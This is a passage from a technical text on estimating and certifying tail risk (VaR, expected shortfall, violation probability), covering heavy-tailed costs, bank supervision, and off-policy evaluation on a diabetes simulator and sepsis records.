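For the tail mean, recall that it equals VaR plus the average overshoot (C − VaR, or zero for runs below VaR) divided by τ. A small error d in the cut-off hardly matters, because raising the cut-off by d adds d to the first term and removes about τ × d/τ = d from the second. The error comes almost entirely from averaging the overshoots. A share τ of runs overshoots at all, and for Pareto costs the average squared overshoot among them is 2 × VaR²/((a − 1)(a − 2)). Dividing by τ² and by n gives the variance of the estimate:

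variance ≈ 2 × VaR²/((a − 1)(a − 2)nτ).

The tail mean itself is VaR × a/(a − 1). Dividing the variance by its square leaves

relative variance = 2(a − 1)/(a²(a − 2)) units.

Danielsson and Zhou prove that the formulas for VaR and the tail mean hold for every power-law tail with a > 2, provided the log is long enough. The last column below gives the number of runs needed for a standard error of 10% at τ = 0.01, calculated from the tail-mean figure.

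| Tail index a | VaR | Violation probability | Tail mean | Runs for a 10% error in the tail mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.44 | 4,400 |
| 2.5 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.96 | 9,600 |
| 2.2 | 0.21 | 1 | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| 2.1 | 0.23 | 1 | 5.0 | 50,000 |

The tail mean is harder to estimate than VaR at every tail index a, because the variance of its estimate is 2(a − 1)/(a − 2) times as large. This factor always exceeds 2 and grows without limit as a approaches 2. The Basel rules reduce this gap by using a larger τ for expected shortfall (2.5% rather than 1%), which puts 2.5 times as many days in the tail. The factor divided by 2.5 is above 1 when a is below 6, so estimates of 97.5% expected shortfall should then be less precise than estimates of 99% VaR.

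The simulations at a = 4 don't show this, probably because the formula understates the standard error of VaR in short logs. For 300 days and a = 4, it predicts a standard error of 14%, but the simulations gave 21%. Only three losses are expected beyond the 99% level in such a log, too few for the large-sample formula to be accurate. For expected shortfall, the formula predicts 16%, much closer to the simulated 19%.

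The tail mean is harder to estimate than the violation probability p only when a is below about 2.48, where 2(a − 1)/(a²(a − 2)) equals 1. At a = 3.31, the average for American stocks, the tail mean's relative variance is about 0.32 times that of p. The finance result therefore does not apply directly to a choice between limiting p and limiting the tail mean.

Part of the difference comes from the units. If a new portfolio makes every loss 10% smaller, VaR and the tail mean both fall by 10%, but p at a fixed threshold falls by 27% when a = 3. The estimate of p has a larger percentage error, but p also changes by a larger percentage. These effects nearly cancel, so the improvement is about as easy to detect from p as from VaR, and easier to detect from p than from the tail mean at any tail index. The table is useful for estimating each quantity to within 10%, but not for testing whether all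 costs have shrunk.

These counts refer to independent runs, so overlapping stretches of a log can't be counted as separate runs. If a bank slides a ten-day window along a 2,500-day log one day at a time, it gets almost 2,500 ten-day losses, but neighbouring windows share nine days. Danielsson and Zhou show that, for independent daily losses with a power-law tail, estimates from these overlapping losses have ten times the variance of estimates from the same number of independent ten-day losses. In a long log, the sliding window therefore gives no more information about the tail than 250 separate windows.

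### When the variance is infinite

At a tail index of 2 or below, the average squared overshoot is infinite and the tail-mean formula no longer applies. The tail mean still exists as long as a is above 1, but its estimate improves more slowly with extra data. The largest of n Pareto costs is typically around n^(1/a), and it contributes about n^(1/a)/n to an average over the log. The typical error therefore shrinks as

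n^(−(1 − 1/a)),

apart from a slowly growing logarithm when a is exactly 2.

With a tail index of a = 1.5, the error in expected shortfall shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many runs. With a = 1.2, halving it takes 64 times as many. Halving the error in VaR or the violation probability takes four times as many runs for any a. The smallest tail index that Danielsson and Zhou estimated for a stock was 1.71, at which halving the error in expected shortfall takes about five times as much data.

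The errors are also lopsided. Most logs lack the enormous costs that make up much of the true tail mean, so their estimates are somewhat too low, which is the dangerous direction for safety. A few logs contain such a cost and give an estimate that is far too high.

### Why a certificate needs an outside limit

If we knew the tail index, we would know how fast an estimate improves with more data, but we still would not have a certificate. Bahadur and Savage's theorem on means, mentioned earlier, rules out a certificate unless some limit comes from outside the data. The argument extends the example of the robot's freak accident to costs with no maximum.

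Suppose a procedure turns a log of n days into a 95% upper bound on the mean loss, and the bound is valid for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean. Take any portfolio A and any sum M, such as a billion euros. Portfolio B has the same losses as A, except that each day it has a tiny probability ε of losing M/ε instead. These rare losses alone contribute ε × M/ε = M to B's mean loss, so the procedure must return at least M for at least 95% of B's logs.

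A log from B contains no giant losses with probability at least 1 − nε, and it is then indistinguishable from a log from A. The procedure must therefore also return at least M for at least 95% − nε of A's logs. We can make M as large as we like, and we can make ε as small as we like by making the giant loss larger to compensate. The procedure must therefore return infinity for at least 95% of A's logs, however mild A's losses are. A rule that ignores the log and returns infinity with probability 95% and zero otherwise would be just as valid and informative.

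The impossibility also applies to the tail mean. The tail mean is never smaller than the ordinary mean, so an upper bound on it would also be an upper bound on the mean. Assuming that the variance is finite, or that the tail index a is 3, doesn't help, because adding one possible giant loss to portfolio A leaves its variance finite and its tail index unchanged. The assumption has to include a numerical limit, such as a maximum cost or a cap on the average of some power of the cost.

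As in the robot example, the argument does not apply to a violation probability, so the Clopper–Pearson bound works for trading losses too. Counting also gives an upper bound on VaR. If a log has 299 independent days, the chance that every loss is below the 99% VaR is at most 0.99^299, just under 5%. The largest loss in the log is therefore a valid 95% upper confidence bound on the 99% VaR, whatever the distribution.

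### What a limit on a moment buys

A cap on the average of C^r, for some power r above 1, limits how expensive a rare accident can be. If that average is at most u, an accident with probability 1/n can cost no more than (un)^(1/r). The amount it can add to the tail mean is then at most about

u^(1/r) × n^(−(1 − 1/r))/τ,

which shrinks as the log grows.

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a = 2.5 and a minimum of €1, the average squared loss is 5, the 99% VaR is €6.30, and the tail mean at τ = 0.01 is €10.50. Even if the bank knows that the average squared loss is at most 10, an accident with probability 1 in 10,000 could cost about €224, which would raise the tail mean to about €12.70. By the same reasoning as for the robot, a valid 95% certificate from 10,000 days can be below €12.70 in at most 14% of logs.

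If the bank is more cautious and assumes only that the average squared loss is at most 100, the accident can cost about €975 and the floor rises to about €20.20. The logged losses are the same in both cases, so the extra €7.50 comes entirely from what the bank assumes about unobserved losses.

### Estimators built for heavy tails

Prashanth and colleagues use a moment cap of this kind directly. Their estimator averages the costs above the estimated VaR but drops any that exceed a moving limit. For the i-th run in the log, the limit is

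(u × i/ln(1/δ))^(1/r),

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With r = 2, u = 10 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 18 at run 100 and 183 at run 10,000. A loss of 50 would be left out if it came at run 100 but counted if it came after about run 750. Early in a log, a single huge loss would dominate the average, and later there are enough other runs to dilute it.

The user must supply both r, which lies between 1 and 2, and u. The theorem also assumes that costs vary continuously. Under these conditions, the chance of a large error falls exponentially as the log grows, even when the variance is infinite. For a fixed confidence level, the error shrinks as n^(−(1 − 1/r))/τ. The amount an accident can add depends on n and τ in the same way, so no estimator can improve on the rate under this assumption.

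Discarding the largest costs lowers the estimate, so the estimate can't serve as a certificate unless a margin is added to it. The theorem establishes how quickly the error shrinks, but its constant depends on the unknown distribution, so a user can't calculate the margin from the theorem.

Bartl and Eckstein (2026), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, do not need to specify u. In one of their simulations, they divide a log of 3,250 runs into 13 blocks of 250, compute the tail mean of each block, and find the 50th and 60th percentiles of the 13 results. Their estimate is the tail mean of the whole log, unless it falls outside the range between those percentiles, in which case they use the nearer percentile. One enormous cost can distort the tail mean of only the block that contains it, so it has little influence on the percentiles.

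One test of the block method used a million simulated logs with Pareto costs, a = 2.2 and τ = 0.1, where the true tail mean is about 5.2. In 1.4% of logs, the ordinary estimate was off by more than 1, and its highest value was 99. The block method was off by that much in 0.16% of logs, and its highest estimate was 7.8. It also did much better than the ordinary estimate at a = 1.5, even though the variance is infinite there and the theorem doesn't apply.

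The theorem requires a finite variance in the tail and a VaR that changes smoothly as τ varies. If a robot falls in about a fraction τ of its runs, its VaR jumps from zero to the cost of a fall, which violates the smoothness condition. With the proven constants, the guarantee at 95% confidence starts at about 755,000 runs for τ = 0.1 and 7.5 million for τ = 0.01, although Bartl and Eckstein expect that better constants are possible.

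More fundamentally, it can't be used as a certificate because the theorem's error margin is a multiple of the tail's true standard deviation, which the user doesn't know. Estimating that standard deviation from the log brings back the original problem, since the estimate will be too small if the log doesn't contain the giant loss.

Bartl and Eckstein list resistance to corrupted data as an advantage of their method. When they replaced three of the 3,250 costs with random values, often in the hundreds, the ordinary estimate changed drastically and theirs barely changed. In a safety log, however, those three costs might be real disasters, and the method would still barely respond to them. The method works well when a stable typical estimate is needed, for example to compare two policies whose records may contain errors. Someone deciding whether a policy is safe should inspect the largest costs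 individually before using an estimator that limits their influence.

### Checking a forecast afterwards

A bank's risk estimate is also a forecast that supervisors can compare with later losses. To check VaR, they only need to count exceedances, the days when the loss is larger than the VaR. If the 99% VaR is right and exceedances are independent, each day has a 1% chance of an exceedance, whatever the shape of the loss distribution. Danielsson and Zhou describe the "traffic light" system that the Basel rules apply to 250 days of trading. Fewer than five exceedances put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. A bank with a correct VaR has an 89% chance of being in the green zone and a 0.025% chance of being in the red zone.

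The test is easy to run but not very sensitive. A bank whose losses exceed its stated VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, still has a 44% chance of being rated green. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that a bank with a tail index of 4 can understate its VaR by at least 5% and still have the same 89% chance of a green rating as a bank that reports accurately. Banks can understate VaR by more when tails are heavier, which rewards them for taking on more tail risk.

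A supervisor can't check expected shortfall with such a count. Instead, the supervisor has to compare the forecast with the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, which is about six losses in 250 days. At a tail index of 3.31, the large-sample formula gives a typical difference of 23% even when the forecast is exactly right. A count with an expected value of 2.5 varies even more in percentage terms, but its distribution is known exactly. The distribution of the average depends on the shape of the tail, which the supervisor is trying to check.

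Forecasts of expected shortfall are also harder to score. A quantity is "elicitable" if some scoring rule gives the best average score to a forecaster who always reports its true value. Squared error is such a rule for the mean. A rule for 99% VaR gives 99 penalty points for every euro by which a loss exceeds the forecast and 1 point for every euro by which it falls short. Danielsson and Zhou note, citing 2011 work by Tilmann Gneiting, that no such rule exists for expected shortfall alone. In 2016, Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed that rules do exist for scoring VaR and expected shortfall together. A supervisor can use these rules to rank two banks' models on the same losses, but the better-ranked model may still underestimate expected shortfall.

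## A diabetes-treatment simulator: judging a new policy from another policy's runs

In the walking-robot and trading-desk examples, we judged each policy from its own runs. Someone who wants to introduce a new policy usually has only runs of the old one. The importance weights then differ from 1, and some runs can count much more than others.

Two groups of researchers have tested the two main methods for this problem on an open-source version of a type-1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Patients with type-1 diabetes inject insulin to control their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose too high, and too much makes it dangerously low.

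In the tests by Chandak and colleagues, a run is one day, simulated minute by minute. A controller computes the dose before a meal as

dose = (current glucose − target glucose)/CF + (meal size)/CR,

and the policy chooses the settings CF and CR. With glucose at 200, a target of 120, CF = 40, a meal of 60 grams of carbohydrate and CR = 15, the dose is 2 + 4 = 6 units.

The second set of tests comes from *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, by Audrey Huang and three colleagues. Their policy chooses among six doses at each of 200 steps. A step scores 1 if glucose is between 70 and 180, −1 if it is higher and −2 if it is lower. Subtracting each score from 1 gives costs of 0, 2 and 3, so a run's total cost C lies between 0 and D = 600.

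In both cases the target policy is a competent controller, and the logging policy mixes it with random choices.

### Reweighting the whole cost distribution

A run's weight w is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. Each probability is the product of that policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the patient's responses. The response probabilities depend on the dose but not on which policy chose it, so they cancel. The weight is therefore the product, over all steps, of the target policy's probability for the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability for it.

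The calculation therefore works without a model of the patient, but it requires the probability with which the logging policy chose each logged action. The logging policy must also have some chance of taking any action that the target policy might take.

Chandak and colleagues estimate the target's whole cost distribution by

F̂(t) = (1/n) Σ w_i × 1{C_i ≤ t},

where 1{C_i ≤ t} is 1 if run i costs at most t and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over all possible logs. To see this, take a single logged run and average its contribution over every run h that could have occurred:

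Σ P_log(h) × [P_target(h)/P_log(h)] × 1{C(h) ≤ t} = Σ P_target(h) × 1{C(h) ≤ t}.

The logging probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the probability that a run of the target policy has a cost of at most t. The same argument works for runs with a cost above t.

The weights average 1 only in expectation, so the final value of F̂ can be above or below 1 for a particular log. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n fixes this but introduces a bias. With a single logged run, for example, the weight cancels, and the run counts as if the target policy had produced it. The bias disappears as the log grows. A tail mean computed from F̂ is biased with either divisor, because it is not a simple average of the weighted runs.

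### When another policy's log is better

The violation probability p has the estimate (1/n) Σ w_i × 1{C_i > c}. The variance of one term is its average square minus p². The square contains w², but one factor of w turns an average over the logging policy's runs into an average over the target's runs, as in the proof above. The average square is therefore p times w̄, where w̄ is the average weight among the target policy's violating runs. Dividing by p² and by n gives

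relative variance = (w̄/p − 1)/n ≈ w̄/(np).

When every weight is 1, this equals the 1/(np) we found for the walking robot. Otherwise, the only weights that affect it are those of violating runs, so large weights on harmless runs don't make this estimate less accurate.

Suppose the target policy violates in 0.5% of runs and all violating runs have the same weight. If the logging policy violates in 5% of runs, that weight must be 0.1, because 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. The table compares this log with one from the target policy itself and one from a more cautious policy.

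| Violations in the log | Weight of each violating run | Relative variance | Runs for a 10% error | 95% upper bound on p from a typical log of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 19/n | 1,900 | 0.54% |
| 0.5% (target's own log) | 1 | 199/n | 19,900 | 0.63% |
| 0.05% | 10 | 1,999/n | 199,900 | 1.05% |

The riskier policy's log is about ten times as informative as the target's own because it contains more violations and, as with the robot, the precision depends on their number. He and colleagues used the same effect when they steered their robot towards difficult terrain. Each certificate in the last column is the Clopper–Pearson bound on the log's violation rate multiplied by the weight, which is valid if no violating run can have a larger weight.

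This advantage depends on the two policies violating in similar ways. Suppose the logging policy still violates in 5% of runs, but nine in ten of these violations follow overdoses that the target policy never gives. Those runs have weight 0, and the other violating runs have weight 1. The relative variance is then 199/n again, because violations with nonzero weight are only as common in this log as violations are in the target's own log. If one violation in 100 had weight 10 and the rest had weight 0, the relative variance would be 1,999/n, as high as with the cautious policy's log.

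Nobody would give patients a riskier treatment to get a better log, but old records may already contain such a log, and a simulator can produce one safely. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, go further and choose individual state–action pairs to simulate. They use a small pilot sample to compute how strongly each pair's random outcomes affect the tail mean, then simulate the most influential pairs more often. If ten pairs occur equally often but only one can affect the tail, the ideal allocation has a tenth of the squared error of equal sampling.

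On a cliff-walking task, in which an agent crosses a grid beside a heavily penalized drop, Bourigault and colleagues' method gave estimates with 76% less squared error than those from complete runs of the target policy with the same number of simulated steps. But a pilot sample can miss a rare disaster, and the method then allocates too few samples to the state where it occurs. They therefore also offer a more cautious version that bases half of the allocation on how often the policy visits each state. The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, so it can't improve a finished log.

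### Severity depends on squared costs

To estimate severity, we also have to count what each violation costs. The average of w_i × C_i × 1{C_i > c} over the log estimates p × S, where S is the severity given violation. By the same steps as before,

relative variance = [(average of w × C² over the target's violating runs)/(p × S²) − 1]/n.

If other runs have zero cost and τ is at least p, dividing this estimate by τ gives an estimate of the tail mean with the same relative variance. In general, the overshoot above VaR replaces C, as in the bank example.

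Because the cost is squared, a log can be good for estimating one quantity and bad for estimating the other. Suppose the target policy still violates in 0.5% of runs, and that 90% of these violations are mild, with a cost of 100, and 10% are severe, with a cost of 500, so S = 140. Another policy's log contains the mild violations ten times as often as the target policy's own log and the severe ones a third as often. The mild violations therefore get a weight of 0.1 and the severe ones a weight of 3.

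| Log | Relative variance of p | Relative variance of p × S |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own | 199/n | 346/n |
| Other policy's | 77/n | 773/n |

Using the other policy's log reduces the number of runs needed to estimate p by about 60% but more than doubles the number needed to estimate the tail mean, even though that log contains about nine times as many violations as the target policy's own. The number of violations in a log is therefore a poor basis for choosing one to estimate the tail mean.

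### A confidence band from weighted runs

To turn the estimated distribution into a certificate, we also need a confidence band. The band we used for the robot requires every logged run to count equally, so it does not apply to weighted runs. Chandak and colleagues build a different band in their universal off-policy estimator.

The first step is to choose a few costs, called "key points". At a key point t, the quantity w × 1{C ≤ t} has a mean equal to the probability that a run under the target policy has cost at most t. Any valid confidence interval for a mean therefore gives an interval for that probability. If the error probabilities of the intervals add up to at most 5%, all the intervals hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence.

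The probability that a run's cost exceeds t can't rise as t increases, so an upper limit at one key point also holds at every higher cost. It applies until the next key point, where a tighter limit replaces it. This gives the band a staircase shape.

To get an upper bound on the tail mean, we take the highest curve in the band and compute

tail mean ≤ ∫ min(1, upper limit on P(C > t)/τ) dt, with t running from 0 to D.

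Suppose D = 600, τ = 0.10, and the band shows that at most 30% of runs cost more than 100, at most 8% more than 200, and at most 2% more than 400. The integral has four pieces:

- From 0 to 100 there is no useful limit, so this piece contributes 100.
- From 100 to 200 the ratio is 0.30/0.10, capped at 1, which contributes another 100.
- From 200 to 400 it is 0.8, which contributes 160.
- From 400 to 600 it is 0.2, which contributes 40.

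The tail mean is at most 400. If the maximum cost D were 6,000 instead of 600, the last piece would contribute 1,120 and the bound would rise to 1,480. The same band limits the violation probability at c = 200 to at most 8% and the median cost to at most 100, and neither limit depends on D.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on the diabetes simulator, a simulated recommender system and a grid world where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They ran 30 trials and drew the estimated distributions from about 95,000 runs each. The number of key points was the logarithm of the number of runs. They used 5% of each log to place the key points and divide the error probability, and the other 95% to compute the band.

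The estimates followed the true distributions closely, and the bounds on the mean were competitive with those from a method designed only for the mean. Bounds on the tail mean took more runs to tighten than bounds on the median. The worked example suggests that this is because bounding the median requires a good interval only near the middle of the curve, while the bound on the tail mean includes all the remaining uncertainty up to D. Chandak and colleagues placed their key points to make the band narrow overall, and they note that someone interested only in the tail mean could place them to tighten that bound instead.

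These tests also involved fairly mild changes of policy. In the diabetes and recommender tests, the logging policy followed the target policy half the time, so no single decision could have a weight above 2.

They also computed bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the log's runs with replacement to make many new logs and measuring how much the estimate varies among them. These intervals were much narrower, but they are not guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time. If a log has no violations, for example, every resampled log has none either, and the bootstrap's upper limit on p is zero. The bootstrap is useful for judging the typical error of an estimate when the log already contains many bad runs, but it does not provide the band's guarantee.

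The band can also allow for a difference between the logged patients and future ones. If the two cost distributions differ by at most ε at every cost value, widening the band by ε keeps it valid. In the worked example, setting ε = 0.01 raises the limit on p from 8% to 9% and the limit on the tail mean from 400 to 440. The value of ε has to come from outside the log.

### Counting expensive runs or cheap ones

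Chandak and colleagues add up the weights of runs whose cost is at most t. Huang and colleagues point out that adding up the weights of runs whose cost is above t can be much more precise in the high-cost tail. The two approaches give the same answer when all weights are 1, or when we divide by the sum of the weights instead of n. Otherwise they can differ greatly.

In this example, each run has a single decision, and the target policy always gives the same one of six doses. The logging policy gives that dose half the time and picks one of the six at random the other half, so it gives the target's dose with probability 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12. Runs with that dose have weight 12/7, or about 1.71, and all others have weight 0. The target again has a violation in 0.5% of runs, and the log has 10,000 runs.

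Adding up the weights of the violating runs estimates p with a standard error of 0.09 percentage points. Estimating p as 1 minus the total weight of the other runs has a standard error of 0.85 percentage points, which is larger than p itself. The error is larger because the number of runs with the target's dose varies from log to log, so the total weight of all runs varies too, and subtracting from 1 counts any shortfall as extra violations.

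Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on their own cliff-walking task. Adding up the high-cost runs was far better for estimating the mean cost and the tail mean, while adding up the low-cost runs was better for estimating the average of the lowest-cost runs. They also propose a combined estimate that uses whichever version has the lower estimated variance at each t.

Treating missing weight as violations can be an advantage for a certificate. Suppose the target policy gives an unusually large dose in 1% of runs and the logging policy gives it in one run in 10,000, so these runs have weight 100. A log of 10,000 runs contains no such dose 37% of the time. If the dose always causes a violation, p is at least 1%, but a log without the dose contains no evidence of this. By the same argument as for the robot's freak accident, a valid 95% certificate can be below 1% in at most 14% of the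 logs that lack the dose.

Unlike the estimate based on violating runs, the estimate based on the other runs accounts for the missing dose, because their weights add up to at most about 99% of the expected total and the missing 1% counts as possible violations. Using the other runs also makes valid bounds easier to compute. Capping very large weights can only reduce the estimated probability of a run without a violation, so a lower limit on that probability stays valid even if the maximum weight is unknown. Subtracting this limit from 1 gives an upper limit on p.

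Adding up the weights of the violating runs alone gives the better estimate of a small p. But an upper limit on p computed this way needs a known maximum weight, so certifying p requires checking that no possible violating run has a huge weight.

A type of accident that 10,000 runs in the target policy's own log could easily miss adds only about 0.01 percentage points to p, whereas the missing dose adds a full percentage point. The largest weight thus makes p harder to certify, much as the maximum cost D does for the tail mean. Anyone who knows both policies can calculate the weights, but D has to come from outside knowledge of the system.

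### Adding a model of the patient

Weights also make estimates noisier, and because they multiply over a run's decisions, the noise is a serious problem for long runs. Huang and colleagues reduce it with a patient model fitted to the log. The model predicts the distribution of the remaining cost from any state, so it can estimate the target's cost distribution without weights. But if the model is wrong, the estimate is biased, and more data may not remove the bias.

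Their "doubly robust" estimator uses the model as a starting point and the weights to correct it. For a run with one decision, the estimate of P(C > t) is

m(target) + w × [1{C > t} − m(logged action)].

Here m(target) is the model's prediction if the target policy chooses the action, and m(logged action) is its prediction for the action in the log. The estimator averages this quantity over all runs. In a longer run, it applies the same correction at every step, replacing t with t minus the earlier costs.

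The weighted corrections cancel the model's error on average, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the model is wrong. With a correct model, the corrections average zero and the estimate is less noisy, because the weights multiply only prediction errors.

How much this helps depends on when the violation becomes predictable. In the single-dose example, the relative variance of the estimate from violating runs is 342/n. A perfect model reduces it only to 341/n, because it can't predict which of the target's runs will be the one in 200 that violates.

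Now suppose a second dose follows, once the violation has occurred or become impossible. This dose has no effect on the outcome, but multiplying by its weight still raises the plain estimate's relative variance to 587/n. With the perfect model, the relative variance stays at 341/n, because the model already predicts the outcome correctly and leaves no correction to weight. The benefit grows with every such decision, and a run of 200 steps can have many.

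Huang and colleagues tested the estimator on 200-step runs of cliff-walking and the diabetes simulator, repeating the experiment 1,000 times on the first and 100 times on the second. Their cliff-walking grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. An ordinary move carries a penalty of 1, a move into the cliff carries a penalty of 100, and in each state the agent has a 5% chance of slipping towards the cliff. To fit the model for the diabetes simulator, they divided its continuous states into a finite number of groups.

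On both tasks, the doubly robust estimates of the distribution, the mean and the tail mean had lower errors than every estimate that used weights alone. With very little data, the model alone sometimes had even lower errors. It predicted mild runs well but severe runs poorly, so it was least reliable in the part of the distribution that matters for safety.

These tests used the worst 25% of runs. (The paper uses α for the level in its theory and for the tail fraction in its experiments.) The tests measured typical error and did not test certificates. Huang and colleagues prove an error bound for the doubly robust estimator, but it must allow for the worst possible model, and for runs of this length it grows with the 200th power of the largest single-step weight.

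Other recent methods avoid multiplying weights by learning the distribution of the remaining cost from one step to the next. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) studies this approach for runs without a fixed end. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses neural networks and shows that estimating the whole distribution can take the same sample size as estimating the mean with conventional methods. However, an estimate with a small error over the whole distribution can still have a large error in the worst 1%.

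*Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) bounds the error in the distribution for one such method, then multiplies that bound by a factor proportional to 1/τ to bound the error in the tail mean.

### How much data any method needs

Huang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which are limits on how accurate any method can be in the worst case. They depend on E[w²], the average squared weight in the log. For the whole distribution, the largest error at any cost t is on average at least a constant times

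√(E[w²]/n),

provided that n is large enough compared with w_max²/E[w²], where w_max is the largest weight. For large n, the weighted estimate F̂, capped at 1, reaches this rate. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) found the corresponding rate for mean rewards in problems with a single decision. In the single-dose example E[w²] is 12/7, so by this measure 12,000 logged runs are worth 7,000 runs of the target policy.

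The proof uses costs that occur about half the time, so the bound describes the middle of the distribution. We can still estimate a small violation probability more accurately, as the formula with w̄ shows.

For the tail mean, they state a lower bound of a constant times

(D/τ) × √(E[w²]/n).

The theorem's lower bound on the error can't hold with the same constant for every τ, even when the two policies are identical and all weights are 1. In that case, the bound is a constant times D/(τ√n), which exceeds D if n is fixed and τ is small enough. But an estimate between 0 and D can never be wrong by more than D. The paper's appendix requires n to be at least w_max²/(8τ²E[w²]), and adding this condition to the theorem removes the contradiction.

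A second contradiction remains, between the stated lower bound and the error that the ordinary estimate can achieve. When all weights are 1 and the log is long enough, that error is about D/√(nτ), by the bound from *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that we used for the robot. If n = 1/τ², which satisfies the appendix's condition, the error is about √τ × D, or 0.03 D for τ = 0.001 and 0.001 D for τ = 0.000001. The stated lower bound is a constant times D at this n, so it could hold only if the constant kept shrinking with τ.

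The error is in one step of the proof, which compares two possible worlds. In one, a run has severity D with probability τ and severity 0 otherwise. In the other, the probability of severity D is τ − δ. The tail means differ by Dδ/τ, so if the two worlds can't be told apart from a log, every method must misestimate the tail mean by about that much in one of them.

To measure how easily one run distinguishes them, the proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and assumes that it is at most 4δ². For small δ, it is actually close to

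δ²/(2τ(1 − τ)),

which is larger than 4δ² when τ is below about 0.15 or above about 0.85. Rare costs make the two worlds easier to tell apart than the proof allows.

The argument does establish the stated bound for tail fractions between those values, provided the log is long enough. For smaller τ, using the correct divergence in the same argument gives a lower bound of a constant times

D × √(E[w²]/(nτ)).

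When all weights are 1, this agrees with the earlier limit for the robot. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* uses a similar pair of worlds to derive the same 1/√τ rate, which is the correct dependence on τ.

A change of policy can still make the error grow as fast as 1/τ if the largest weights fall on the worst runs. In the earlier example, the target gives the large dose in 1% of runs and the logging policy gives it once in 10,000. Suppose τ = 0.01 and the target's worst 1% of runs are the runs with this dose, with costs that vary widely up to D. The tail mean then depends on runs that are 100 times rarer in the log than they would be in the target's own log. Estimating it takes about 100 times as many runs, whereas a calculation based on E[w²], which is only about 2, would give twice as many.

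## Intensive-care records: long treatments and few usable patients

The diabetes researchers knew the probability of every logged dose and could simulate as many patients as they liked. Researchers who use hospital records don't know these probabilities and have a limited number of patients. Much of the evidence on how these limits affect evaluation comes from studies of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and adjust the doses many times during a stay.

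Most studies use MIMIC-III, an anonymised database of more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston from 2001 to 2012. A run is one patient's stay, usually divided into four-hour steps. At each step, doctors choose among five dose levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible treatments. The logging policy is how the doctors chose among these treatments.

### Studies from 2018 to 2026

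The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the system learned from 17,083 MIMIC-III patients and assigned each patient to one of 750 states at every step. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that its treatments were on average reliably better than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

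Five months earlier, three of the same researchers had warned about such evidence in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). They and their co-authors trained a policy on 19,275 patients and plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses. Mortality was again lowest where the two agreed, but the curves were similar for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will agree with the doctors mainly on healthier patients.

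Reweighting avoids this particular mistake, but it leaves few usable patients. The effective sample size is the number of runs of the target policy itself that would be as informative as the reweighted log. Researchers usually estimate it as

(Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i²,

which equals n if all weights are equal and 1 if a single patient has all the weight. Gottesman and colleagues used a more generous measure, the number of patients with a weight above zero.

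Later studies report similar difficulties. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) varied the length of a time step. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose treatments and a separate model of patient outcomes choose among them. Rhee (2026) studied drug choices after a stroke, with only two decisions per patient, in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*.

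| Study | Patients | Decisions per patient | Outcome | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | 19,275 | 13 on average | Death within 90 days (21%) | 25 of 3,855 tested |
| Sun and Tang, four-hour steps | 18,377 | Up to 20 | Death by discharge or end of record (5.9%) | 162 of about 2,760 tested |
| Sun and Tang, one-hour steps | 18,377 | Up to 80 | As above | 48 of about 2,760 tested |
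| Pei and colleagues, policy that maximises predicted value | 500 in the test | One every four hours | Outcome at end of stay | 1.0 of 500 |
| Rhee (stroke) | 44,894 | 2 | Disability after three months | 94 of 44,894 |

Sun and Tang's figures are this high because they capped large weights, made the target policy imitate the doctors 10% of the time, and rejected candidate policies with small effective sample sizes. Even so, 162 patients with a 5.9% death rate give a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The four-hour policy had an estimated survival rate of 94.9% (95% interval 92.5% to 96.7%), against 94.1% for the doctors. Among the candidates, estimated survival approached 100% as the effective sample size shrank, probably because a small group of patients often includes no deaths.

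Death is a binary outcome, so its tail mean follows from its probability, and the violation probability p is the natural quantity to estimate. Organ damage also varies in severity. *EHR-MPC* (2026) scores treatments by the change in a patient's SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure that runs from 0 to 24, so severity has a known maximum. Length of stay also varies in severity but has no obvious maximum, and it can make death look like a mild outcome, because a patient who dies on the first day has a short stay.

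### How weights grow with the length of a run

A run's weight is the product of one ratio per step. Suppose the ratios are independent and each has an average square of m. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so after T steps

E[w²] = m^T.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, call this the horizon amplification of variance.

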